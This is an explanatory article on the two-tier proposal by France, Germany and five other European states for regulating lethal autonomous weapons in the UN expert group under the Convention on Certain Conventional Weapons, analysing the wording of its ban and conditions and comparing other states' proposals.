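# The Franco-German two-tier proposal on autonomous weapons in the UN expert group in Geneva

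## The Geneva talks and the papers France and Germany put forward

The two-tier proposal is a plan for international rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. France and Germany proposed it in 2021, and Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden joined them in proposing a second version in 2022. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control, and allow other lethal weapons with autonomous functions only if their use complied with the law and humans kept control and remained accountable.

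The sponsors submitted both versions to a group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's powers and the way it makes decisions explain a good deal about how the sponsors drafted them.

### The convention and its expert group

The CCW is a UN treaty of 1980. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, quotes the UN's description of its purpose as "to ban or restrict the use of specific types of weapons" that cause soldiers unjustifiable suffering or affect civilians indiscriminately. The convention is mostly a framework for separate protocols, which contain the actual bans and limits. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, and each binds only the states that accept it. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite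 the protocol on blinding lasers. Egypt reminded the other delegations in 2017 that negotiators had not needed to define blinding lasers before starting work on that protocol, according to Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*.

France put autonomous weapons on the CCW's agenda in 2013, for which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a ban, thanked it. Informal meetings of experts followed from 2014 to 2016, led by Germany and France, according to the EU. In December 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which began work in 2017. Any state that has joined the CCW (a "High Contracting Party") may take part. According to *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler 2022), a commentary for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a Berlin think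 tank, there were 125 such states in July 2022, but only about eighty took part.

The GGE discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), writes reports and makes recommendations, but it cannot adopt a treaty. The CCW's parties decide what to do with its work at their annual meeting or at a review conference. According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the group's first mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". In 2019 the parties added the task of considering, clarifying and possibly developing aspects of the "normative and operational framework", a phrase that recurs in the titles of the 2021 papers. A later mandate went further, requiring the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

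The Geneva talks run on consensus, so any state can block a text. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, several delegations, India and Cuba in particular, resisted most of the GGE's draft report at the end of 2021, and the Belgian chair had to turn it into a summary under his sole responsibility. States can also use procedure to obstruct the talks. Acheson (2022) reports in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* that Russia kept the group from meeting in formal mode in March 2022, just after it invaded Ukraine. In November 2023 Russia rejected every proposal the chair made for the annual meeting of CCW parties, and that meeting also stayed informal throughout, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme for which Acheson writes. Human Rights Watch (2022) complained that objectors had repeatedly blocked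 proposals for a binding instrument although most states favoured one. A proposal in this forum therefore has to offer something to states that insist on a treaty without losing the states that refuse one.

### The law and the guiding principles

The common ground in Geneva is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules carry most of the argument:

- **Distinction** obliges attackers to tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former.
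- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage.
- **Precautions in attack** oblige commanders to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and to call the attack off if the target proves to be civilian or the harm excessive.

The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when. Belgium raised this at the GGE in March 2019, and Austria said it could not see how leaving target selection to a machine would be compatible with international law. Estonia disagreed, arguing that weapons have no legal duties, so what matters is whether an operator can use the weapon lawfully. *Convergence?* (Kayser and Beck 2019), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, records all three statements. France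 stood closer to Estonia. Bruun writes that in 2021 France argued, alongside Japan, Russia and the United States, that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement and that delegating some tasks to machines may even improve compliance. A government with that view has little reason to want a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets.

In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on LAWS, lettered a to k. The GGE had drawn up ten of them the year before; the one added later concerns the interaction between humans and machines. The principles are not binding, but no state had objected to them, and almost every clause of the two-tier papers builds on them.

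| Letter | Subject of the principle |
|---|---|
| a | IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS |
| b | Humans keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons |
| c | Human-machine interaction should ensure that use of the weapon is lawful |
| d | Accountability, including a responsible chain of human command and control |
| e | Legal review: a state's check, before it adopts a weapon, of whether international law would forbid its use |
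| f | Safeguards against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists |
| g | Risk assessment and mitigation during design, testing and deployment |
| h | Possible use of the technology to uphold compliance with IHL |
| i | No anthropomorphising of the technology |
| j | No hampering of progress in, or access to, peaceful uses |
| k | The CCW as an appropriate framework, balancing military necessity and humanitarian concerns |

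### The papers in order

The first Franco-German paper, CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4, dates from the GGE's opening session in November 2017 and contains no two-tier plan. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it as "For consideration by the Group of Governmental Experts". Acheson reports that France and Germany told the session a prohibition was premature and proposed a political declaration, a code of conduct that would bind states politically but not legally, and a body of technical experts within the CCW.

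Japan found the paper "persuasive and valuable" and Switzerland supported a declaration in principle. The United States did not want even a declaration. Cuba and Brazil disliked the idea of an expert body with limited membership, and Algeria could not envision voluntary measures without a binding instrument. Of the five states that would join France and Germany in 2022, the Netherlands and Spain already backed a declaration, while Finland and Sweden argued that national weapons reviews were the best way to deal with the problem. Norway was concerned about whether such weapons could comply with IHL and who would be responsible for them.

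Two papers followed four years later, both officially dated 27 September 2021. France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (CCW/GGE.1/2021/WP.4) separates "fully" from "partially" autonomous lethal weapons and asks states to renounce the former and regulate the latter. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (CCW/GGE.1/2021/WP.5) turns the same idea into an outline for an agreed text, with a preamble, a set of commitments and a list of national measures. The two governments kept the committee of technical experts from 2017 and referred to their earlier "non-paper" (an informal paper).

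Both texts were in circulation before September, so that date is a little misleading. France (2021) had posted its own as a written contribution by August, and Bruun notes that a Franco-German proposal inspired the distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons in the GGE chair's paper, first circulated that month. The aim was to have recommendations ready for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, which France was to chair. In November the French delegation organised an informal seminar that most delegations attended.

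Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden put forward the third paper, *Working paper* (CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.7), before the GGE's session of 25 to 29 July 2022, where Germany introduced it. The UN issued it on 9 August. The sponsors wanted to offer a structure for recommendations in that year's report, "not to present an already complete package". They first used the label "two-tier approach" in this paper, which no longer included the committee of technical experts. The label appears in neither of the 2021 papers.

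Across the three papers, the sponsors cited every guiding principle by letter except i, and only France cited h. They sometimes departed from the text. Principle j protects peaceful uses of the technology, but the joint papers invoke it for "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, and France's own paper extends it to progress "in the military field". Principle k describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework", while the joint papers call it "the appropriate forum". The latter wording mattered to campaigners who wanted to take the subject to another forum. After the July 2022 session, Moyes (2022), in *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely*, called the insistence of Germany, Norway, the Netherlands and others on the CCW "increasingly desperate". In November 2024, France's *Working Paper* (2024) again put the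 CCW first.

France and Germany submitted no joint working paper in 2023. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists six papers on its page for that year's expert group: one each from Austria, Palestine, Pakistan and Russia, one from seven states including the United States and the United Kingdom, and one from fourteen mostly Latin American states. Neither France nor Germany signed any of them. Supporters argued for the two-tier approach in statements that year, including a joint statement by 52 states in May.

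A further working paper, CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.3, followed in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists its sponsors as Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway. Only three of the seven 2022 sponsors were among them.

### Why the sponsors wrote them

The clearest motive was to find a text that every state could accept, as the consensus rule required. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that the GGE had very different proposals before it by July 2022. Ten states, among them Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, wanted a road map towards a new CCW protocol. The United States, the United Kingdom and four partners offered principles and good practices, and Russia denied that any new rules were necessary. The seven European states took a position in between, combining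 the language of prohibition from one side with the other's reliance on existing IHL and national measures. They left open whether the result should be a treaty, a declaration or something else.

The two-tier proposal was a real change from 2017, when France and Germany thought it was too early to prohibit anything, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. France had long used the term LAWS only for weapons without any human supervision, and Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, dates France's public renunciation of fully autonomous lethal weapons to 2013. A commitment not to build them therefore required no change from the French armed forces.

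France lacked an account of the weapons it did want until its Defence Ethics Committee supplied one. Jeangène Vilmer sat on this committee, which advises the armed forces minister. The minister asked for its view in January 2020, and the committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* followed on 29 April 2021. The members rejected weapons that can change their own rules of operation, because these would break the chain of command, offer no assurance of compliance with IHL, and contradict military ethics and the constitutional principle that the government must have its forces freely at its disposal. But they accepted "partially autonomous" weapons, which carry out tasks such as identifying and engaging targets within limits set by a commander, and saw military benefits in speed, precision and the protection of soldiers.

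France acknowledged in its September paper that it had drawn on the committee's text, and some of the wording is identical, including the call for "a chain of responsibility, command and internal control". The committee also wanted research on autonomy to continue, partly so that French forces could defend themselves against an enemy's fully autonomous weapons. France had a programme with the manufacturers Dassault and Thales to develop artificial intelligence for combat aircraft, about which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had written to it in 2018. It was also developing the Future Combat Air System with Germany and Spain, and parts of that system were to have autonomous functions. A ban on all autonomy in targeting might well have affected such projects, while a ban on weapons beyond all human control probably would not have.

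In their 2018 coalition agreement, Germany's governing parties rejected autonomous weapons "devoid of human control" and called for a worldwide ban on them. *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, a 2018 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes a government facing competing pressures from a public uneasy about military matters, hopes for a German AI industry and the wish for a common position with France, which would not support a full ban. On this reading, Germany joined France in backing a political declaration to try to please everyone. Frank Sauer, a German specialist on these weapons, thought the declaration was a good first step but feared that some states would sign it to prevent any further steps.

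The two-tier formula fitted the German promise better because it contained a prohibition. The next German coalition, formed at the end of 2021, pledged to work towards outlawing lethal autonomous weapons "completely beyond the control of humans". The coalition agreement came too late to have shaped the September paper, but its wording is close enough to the paper's to suggest that the paper influenced the agreement, or that officials used the same existing phrases in both.

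Germany's pledge was only one sentence long. In July 2022, the month Germany introduced the seven-state paper, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues wrote that Germany, unlike France, had no national position on autonomous weapons. They suspected differences between the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry, and noted that Berlin tends to seek agreement with partners such as the United States, France and the Netherlands before acting. They credited France with initiating the 2021 distinction, which Germany had supported, and recommended that Germany build a national position on it.

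## The first tier: which weapons would be prohibited

Every version of the plan contained a ban, but the sponsors described the banned weapon differently each time, and only France defined it. In a 2021 paper of its own, France called a weapon "fully" autonomous if it could act without human supervision and independently of a chain of command. Such a weapon would set its own objectives, or change its initial programme or its mission framework "without any human validation".

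The weapons France calls "partially" autonomous, like those its Defence Ethics Committee had accepted, can still find and engage targets on their own within limits set by a commander. France drew the line between choosing a mission and carrying it out, so a weapon that selects which vehicle to destroy or which person to shoot can be permitted.

The French framework did not cover remotely piloted or automated systems, non-lethal weapons, or weapons that use autonomy only for low-level functions such as camouflage or holding altitude.

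### Three versions of the ban

| Paper | Weapons banned | Banned acts |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2021 | "Fully" autonomous lethal weapons, as France defines them | Develop, acquire, use |
| France and Germany, 2021 | Fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human chain of command and control" | Develop, produce, acquire, deploy, use |
| Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, 2022 | Fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" | Develop, produce, acquire, deploy, use |

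The joint papers would ban more acts than France's own paper. None of the three papers would ban transferring the weapons to other states, but a state that may not produce or acquire them will rarely have any to transfer.

The bigger change is in the description of the weapon. France and Germany kept the phrase "fully autonomous" but dropped the explanation that France gave in its own paper. Their test was whether the weapon operates "completely outside" human command and control, rather than whether it can rewrite its mission. Both joint papers still require human approval for "any substantial modification of the mission's parameters", but as a condition on permitted weapons. A weapon that made such a change without approval would break that condition. Whether it would also be banned depends on how one reads "completely outside".

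The 2022 wording is harder to interpret than the 2021 wording. France and Germany had referred to a single condition, a human chain of command and control, which the seven states split into "human control" and "a responsible chain of command". If an officer orders a weapon into action and nobody can then steer it or call it back, the weapon is outside human control but arguably still inside a chain of command. The ban would not cover this weapon if it applies only when both conditions are missing. The sponsors probably did not intend this, but a government that wanted to keep such a weapon could argue for that reading.

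### Unlawful weapons and uncontrolled weapons

The 2022 paper contains two tests. The compliance test is whether anybody can use a weapon lawfully, and the control test is whether any human is in charge of it. In the preamble, the seven states wanted CCW parties to recognise that autonomous weapons failing the compliance test are "de facto prohibited", and "therefore" that weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command are unlawful. In the operative part, where states would make their commitments, the ban covers only weapons that fail the control test.

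The "therefore" depends on an unstated premise, that nobody can use a weapon lawfully if no human controls it. The sponsors had some grounds for this premise, because the GGE had agreed by consensus in 2019 that human judgement is essential to lawful use, and that armed forces must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions "through a chain of responsible command and control". A weapon with no chain of command behind it cannot meet these conditions. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom, and the United States reprinted both conclusions in an annex to their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

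In 2021 France had argued more cautiously, much as its Defence Ethics Committee had, that fully autonomous weapons "could not provide any sustainable assurance" of compliance with IHL. But the lack of such assurance does not quite make lawful use impossible. A well-designed machine might hit only tanks for years without supervision. States that see human control as part of the law will easily conclude that these weapons cannot be used lawfully. Acheson (2023) reports in *Taking on the War-Builders* that Israel's delegation argued in March 2023 that IHL contains no obligation of human control, because it does not prescribe how states should comply. A government with that view could accept the sentence about de facto prohibition and still reject the conclusion drawn from it.

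The difference between the two tests is clearest for a weapon that is under command but inherently indiscriminate, such as one whose sensors cannot tell an army truck from a school bus. An officer may launch it, watch it and be able to switch it off, but nobody can direct it at military targets alone. The preamble therefore treats it as de facto prohibited, while the operative ban does not mention it because humans are in control.

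This weapon would instead fall under the second tier, in which states would commit to develop, produce, acquire or use autonomous weapons only if they ensured compliance with international law. No state could ensure that for this weapon, so a state that kept both commitments would not have it. However, each government would decide whether the weapon complied through its own legal review, and other states might never learn the result, whereas a ban naming the weapon would apply whatever a national reviewer thought. The 2021 joint paper relied even more on the compliance condition, since its preamble did not mention de facto prohibition.

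The sponsors' summary of their plan is unclear about which weapons would be prohibited. They based the two-tier approach on the recognition that autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL are de facto prohibited, but in the next paragraph they proposed to outlaw only those outside human control. The first statement implies a wider ban than the second provides.

Canada objected to another word in that summary, which said that weapons that cannot comply with IHL "should not be developed or used". Acheson reports that at the July 2022 session Canada pointed out that states already have a legal obligation, so the text ought to say "must". Canada was plainly right about use. The GGE's 2019 conclusions, which France, Germany and everyone else had agreed to, state that a weapon in this area "must not be used" if it is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. The seven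 sponsors were therefore proposing a basis for new consensus that was weaker on use than the existing one. The case is less clear for development. The 2019 conclusion covers only use, and guiding principle e obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful but does not explicitly require them to stop work on it if so. The sponsors could have written "must not be used and should not be developed", but they used "should" for both.

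### Three hypothetical weapons

Three invented examples show how the tests work in practice.

The ban would not cover a drone whose pilot watches the video from a control room, chooses a target and fires, because a human controls it throughout. France excludes remotely piloted systems by name, though the joint papers do not. If the drone has no autonomy beyond an autopilot, the conditions of the second tier would hardly affect it either. The pilot must still obey IHL, as the user of any weapon must.

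A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. A commander might send one to search a valley for air-defence radars for two hours. The munition compares the signals it picks up with a library of radar emissions and dives on a match without anyone confirming the target. France considers it only partially autonomous, though most people would call it an autonomous weapon, because the commander chose the mission and the munition cannot change it. The joint papers would not ban it either, because an officer is responsible for it and has limited where, when and what it can strike. It belongs in the second tier, but would not meet that tier's requirements if it could not tell a military radar from one at a civilian airport.

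A swarm of armed drones might have software that can generate new objectives after launch. Its operators could send it to guard a bridge, and it could switch to attacking a headquarters without anybody's approval. France had this kind of weapon in mind, and its definition covers it. The sponsors surely meant the joint papers to ban it, but the wording leaves room for doubt. Somebody launched the swarm, presumably on orders, so its owner could say that it was never "completely" outside a chain of command.

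### Whether the ban covers anything

Critics take this doubt much further, arguing that the ban covers only weapons no army wants and adds nothing to existing law. The sharpest criticism comes from Article 36, a British organisation against harm from weapons, directed by Richard Moyes. In a discussion paper on the seven-state text, Article 36 argued that the formulation "fails to draw a useful normative boundary", called it incoherent and a political and intellectual dead end, and urged the sponsors to abandon it. It did find useful content in their text on "appropriate human control". In *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere* (2023), it called the prohibition "fantastical".

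Acheson argues that every weapon has some human engagement behind it, because people have to develop, deploy and use it, and in an army they do so within a chain of command. No weapon therefore operates completely outside human control, except perhaps weapons that other machines build and deploy. On this view, France is offering to prohibit something that cannot exist, while the real problem is people building machines that select and attack targets using sensors and software.

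The argument that the first tier would ban nothing is strong against the joint papers, which depend heavily on the word "completely". It is weaker against France's own definition, which describes behaviour that engineers could conceivably produce. A weapon that learns in the field might come to attack things that its commander never specified. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted to the UK Parliament for Article 36, Minor (2023) asked the British government whether it would accept a system in which the characteristics of possible targets can change after activation without a human certifying them. Such a system is close to the one in France's definition, which modifies its programme without human validation. The sponsors left that definition out of the joint papers, giving up the part of the French text that best answers the argument.

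The ban would add a little to existing law, so the complaint that it adds nothing is also slightly too strong. The rule that the GGE restated in 2019 concerns use. A promise not to develop, produce or acquire a weapon applies in peacetime, before anyone has used it, and spares states an argument about whether some lawful use might exist. But the sponsors made this addition look even smaller by calling these weapons already unlawful.

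In 2022 the sponsors noted that the guiding principles, the final declaration of the 2021 review conference and the recent proposals to the GGE all acknowledged that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that states should not develop or use any that could not be used lawfully. They wanted the GGE to seek consensus on a plan based on these points. If every CCW party accepted it, no government could later claim that the law was unclear on weapons beyond all human control.

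A narrow ban was also one that military powers might accept, though the sponsors did not argue this in their paper. There is some evidence for it. The United Kingdom opposed new law, but Minor notes that it had already declared systems that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable. China proposed a prohibition of its own. But Russia, one of the most important military powers, was still refusing any new prohibition in July 2022, and by keeping the ban narrow the sponsors had lost the support of people who wanted a wider one.

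### Where others drew the line

China's category is narrower still. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), tabled at the same session as the seven-state text, lists five features of an "unacceptable" weapon:

- lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way to terminate the operation once it has started
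- indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that the device learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations

When Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, China replied that the five characteristics had to be taken together. A weapon with an off switch is therefore not "unacceptable", however indiscriminate it is. Nor would the hypothetical swarm be, if its operators could recall it or if it attacked only soldiers. "Acceptable" weapons must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time, so a weapon that nobody can stop but that does not learn is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. China did go further than the Europeans in one respect, by suggesting that states work towards a legal instrument modelled on the blinding lasers protocol.

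The six states behind the US-led draft articles used the compliance test that the Europeans had left in their preamble. Their first article prohibits designing autonomous weapons to target civilians or spread terror among them, to conduct attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or to conduct attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. It also prohibits the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons, which makes the truck-and-bus weapon easier to deal with. But the six states say the articles create no legal obligation, and the advocacy group Article 36 thought they added little clarity about what would be prohibited.

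A test of this kind would also prohibit hardly any weapons if one lawful use, such as in an empty desert, were enough to pass it. Russia argued in March 2023 that states need prohibit only weapons for which there is clear evidence that no use could ever respect IHL. It added that, because many highly autonomous weapons are already in service, all such weapons might be usable in some circumstances.

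Austria took the opposite course and made control demanding. In Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023), the people who authorise a weapon's use must meet three conditions:

- They understand what will trigger it.
- They assess the setting in which it will operate.
- They limit the duration, area and number of its attacks so that they can make informed legal judgements, and they can interrupt it if it leaves the context they judged.

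Austria would prohibit any system that cannot meet all three. The seven European states proposed similar requirements, but as conditions on permitted weapons. Austria would therefore ban any type of weapon that is opaque and that its operators cannot predict, while the seven would treat it as a regulated weapon that fails its conditions.

The State of Palestine (2023) likewise wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. It introduced the idea of a "nominal human input", such as an operator clicking to accept a target without considering what the target is. Under its proposal, such a click does not count as human intervention, so the weapon remains autonomous. The joint papers have no such rule, so a government could cite the same click as proof that its weapon is not "completely" outside human control.

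Palestine would also ban every autonomous weapon designed or used to target humans directly. It objected on ethical grounds that such a weapon must reduce a person to data such as shape, temperature or gait. It also had a legal reason: a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and a weapon relying on a profile written in advance may not detect the change. Austria would prohibit weapons that select and engage people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person", which leaves open whether any such weapon could be acceptable. Austria repeated both of its prohibitions in a 2024 submission to the UN.

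The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, has called for the same kind of ban, and repeated the call in August 2026. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed to prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations against civilians or against wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. It also feared that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

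The stricter proposals from Palestine and the ICRC could still allow the radar-hunting munition, with limits on time and area. Both give military radars as an example of an acceptable type of target, because a radar's legal status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. If the munition's maker replaced its library of radar signals with images of armed men, both proposals would ban it outright. Under the Franco-German plan it would stay in the second tier, because the same commander would still be sending it on the same kind of mission.

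In January 2024, SIPRI presented a very similar comparison to government advisers and other experts in Stockholm, using one imaginary loitering munition for attacking armour and another for attacking people. In *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bruun (2024) reports that the participants broadly agreed that humans must make targeting decisions, but that the types of target a weapon may attack were among their main points of disagreement. Bruun lists the French split between "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons as one of several ways to build the two tiers. For SIPRI's own analysis, she chose another, whose first tier prohibits all types and uses of autonomous weapons that would be unlawful in every circumstance.

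## The second tier: conditions on all other weapons with autonomous functions

Most of the 2022 paper concerns weapons that armies would be allowed to keep. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) wanted CCW parties to "develop, produce, acquire, modify, deploy or use" them only under four conditions: compliance with international law, appropriate human control, human responsibility and accountability, and risk mitigation. They did not say how much autonomy a lethal weapon must have for these conditions to apply.

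The sponsors' summary presented control, responsibility and risk mitigation as ways of ensuring compliance with IHL, but the operative part gives these three conditions and compliance itself equal rank. A weapon that hit only lawful targets would still fail to meet the conditions if its operators did not understand it. Governments that think IHL prescribes only results, as Israel argued in 2023, would therefore be accepting a new requirement.

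### Compliance and legal review

States would have to ensure compliance when "studying, acquiring, adopting or modifying" a weapon, and when using it. Before use, the main tool is the legal review, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. (The British organisation takes its name from this article.)

Guiding principle e covers the study, development, acquisition and adoption of new weapons. Both joint papers add modification, which matters because a software update can change what a weapon recognises as a target. The sponsors did not say how large a change would require a new review. The United Kingdom had asked in March 2022 whether machine learning makes repeated reviews necessary, according to *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison by the UN's disarmament research institute.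 Twenty-three other states, including Austria, Mexico and Switzerland, considered reviews useful but insufficient.

### Human control over the life cycle

The sponsors divided control among the people who build, approve and use a weapon. Humans must always have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will act foreseeably once activated, so that they can determine whether its actions conform to the law, the rules of engagement and their own intentions. Developers, commanders and operators must therefore understand, as far as their roles require, how the weapon works, what effects it has and how it is likely to interact with its environment.

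This understanding should enable commanders and operators to predict the weapon's behaviour, so they can judge an attack before launch, and to explain it afterwards, which helps investigators. The sponsors did not say how detailed the explanation must be. It might be enough to establish that a munition hit a bus because the bus had the heat signature of a tank. A stricter reading would require an account of how the software made the match, which is difficult with machine learning because engineers often cannot see the steps between input and output.

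Bruun reports that about half of the experts SIPRI brought together in 2024 would have prohibited a munition that used machine learning to recognise targets, because nobody could trace a violation back through the software. The others replied that IHL does not require this kind of explanation, and that clear roles and limits on use are enough to identify who was responsible. Both groups could accept the word "explain" in the joint papers.

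During development, people must test and certify the weapon to establish how reliable and predictable it is, and review whether it complies with IHL. During deployment, they must set the rules of use and engagement and a precise framework for the mission, including its objective, the types of target, and limits in space and time that "may vary according to the situation and context". They must also monitor whether the weapon remains reliable and usable.

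During use, humans should judge whether each attack complies with IHL and so "take critical decisions over the use of force". The sponsors listed three measures for this phase: human approval for substantial changes to the mission, communication links, and a way to switch the weapon off if necessary, "unless technically not feasible".

In July 2022 Moyes, whose organisation rejected the first tier, saw states converging on two of these elements, understanding how a system functions and limiting where and for how long it operates. Moyes also saw growing recognition that systems which rule out such control should be prohibited, whereas the seven sponsors only made control a condition.

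### A radar-hunting munition as an illustration

The radar-hunting loitering munition can illustrate these duties. The weapon, the mission and all the figures are fictional.

The munition can fly for two hours and search 100 square kilometres, and its library contains the signals of three types of military radar. During development, the maker flies it past civilian transmitters 1,000 times over open ground, and it dives on a transmitter in 4 of those flights. In narrow valleys, where rock reflects the signals, it does so in 60 of 1,000 flights. The legal reviewers approve the weapon but forbid its use in valleys where civilian radars are operating. Other reviewers might have rejected it, since the sponsors set no acceptable error rate. SIPRI's experts could not agree on one either. Many thought 85 per cent accuracy in recognising tanks was too low for any use, while some would have accepted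 it if a failed munition simply hit the ground.

A commander wants to use the munition to clear a valley of air defences, and has to make several choices before launch:

- **Targets:** The commander removes one of the three radar types from the library because a nearby airport uses a similar model.
- **Area:** The search covers 36 square kilometres and leaves out a town with a weather radar.
- **Time:** The munition may search for 40 minutes, because an aid convoy will enter the valley in an hour.
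- **Expected harm:** The commander judges whether destroying a radar would justify the likely harm to people living nearby.

The sponsors prescribed none of these figures. Another commander might allow the full two hours and 100 square kilometres over an empty desert and still comply.

After twenty minutes the munition has found nothing, and its software calculates that a radar is probably operating in the next valley. Flying there would surely count as a substantial modification of the mission, so a human would have to approve it. Taking another route within the 36 square kilometres probably would not count as one. Then a ridge blocks the radio signal. Nobody can approve the change, so the munition has to stay in its search area, but nobody can call it off if the convoy arrives early.

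If the words "unless technically not feasible" apply only to deactivation, the commander may still be complying even though nobody can stop the munition. But the words come at the end of the list, so a government could read them as applying to all three measures. The munition could then go to the next valley without approval, which is close to the behaviour that France wanted to ban.

It is also unclear whether feasibility depends on the weapon as built or on what engineers could have built. An army might leave out the radio to save weight, then argue that remote deactivation is not technically feasible. China's rule that humans must always be able to suspend an "acceptable" weapon has no exception for technical feasibility.

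Even the requirement for communication links is open to interpretation. The seven states listed the links as a separate measure, but Anand and Puscas paraphrase the clause as requiring human approval for changes to the mission's parameters "or its communication links". On that reading, the army would have no duty to maintain a link.

According to Acheson, Canada said on 25 July 2022 that retaining human control over the whole life cycle does not necessarily mean exercising real-time control over all systems in all cases. Acheson reports no reply from the sponsors, but their text supports Canada's interpretation. Much of the control they describe takes place before launch, and the exception for deactivation would be unnecessary if somebody always had to be able to intervene. France has since said that the degree and timing of control depend on the system, the context and the mission plan,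 according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026).

SIPRI's hypothetical anti-armour munition was a similar case, since it could search 20 square kilometres for up to two hours without a link to an operator. Most of the experts tolerated it in an area without civilians, mainly because a tank is likely to remain a lawful target throughout the attack. But many thought that control should include the ability to cancel an attack until the last minute.

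### Responsibility and accountability

The third condition applies if the fictional munition hits the weather radar after all. Humans remain responsible in all circumstances, and states can never transfer that responsibility to machines. To preserve it, states should adopt doctrines and procedures, train commanders and operators, and use the weapon within a responsible chain of command in which humans decide on deployment and validate the rules.

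For accountability, the sponsors wanted after-action reviews, ways to report violations, investigations of credible allegations, disciplinary procedures and, as appropriate, the prosecution of people suspected of grave breaches. The requirement for after-action reviews has an even wider exception, "unless technically or operationally not feasible". The munition destroys its own memory when it explodes, and the wreckage may lie behind enemy lines, so the army could probably invoke the exception on both technical and operational grounds. The duty to investigate has no such exception, but investigators might have little evidence beyond what the munition transmitted before the ridge blocked its signal.

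Cuba objected in July 2022 that the seven-state paper did not refer to state responsibility and focused only on human accountability. State responsibility means that a state answers internationally for the wrongful acts of its armed forces, whether or not it punishes the soldiers involved. France replied that paragraph 2(c) proposed measures to ensure the accountability of states alongside humans. The 2022 paper as issued has no paragraph 2(c), but the 2021 paper does, so France may have been citing the older text or a draft.

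If Cuba meant that the issued text did not mention state responsibility, it was mistaken, because the third condition describes human responsibility as a "basis for State and individual responsibility". But the measures that follow all concern how a state manages, investigates and punishes people, not what it owes to those it has wronged. The US-led group and the ten states that wanted a road map to a new protocol were more explicit, affirming that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act involving these weapons. According to Acheson (2022) in *Road to nowhere*, the expert group's report that week lost its detailed conclusions on human control but kept a line on state responsibility.

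Cuba also said that it makes no legal sense to talk of "increasing" compliance with IHL, because a state either complies or does not. This criticism applies better to Russia's paper, which Cuba discussed in the same intervention. Anand and Puscas describe Russia's paper as including measures that may "increase IHL compliance", whereas the seven states wrote about ensuring it. France did not address the point in its reported reply.

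### Risk mitigation

The fourth condition, a single line, requires "tailored risk mitigation measures and appropriate safeguards regarding safety and security". The sponsors referred to guiding principles f and g but gave no examples.

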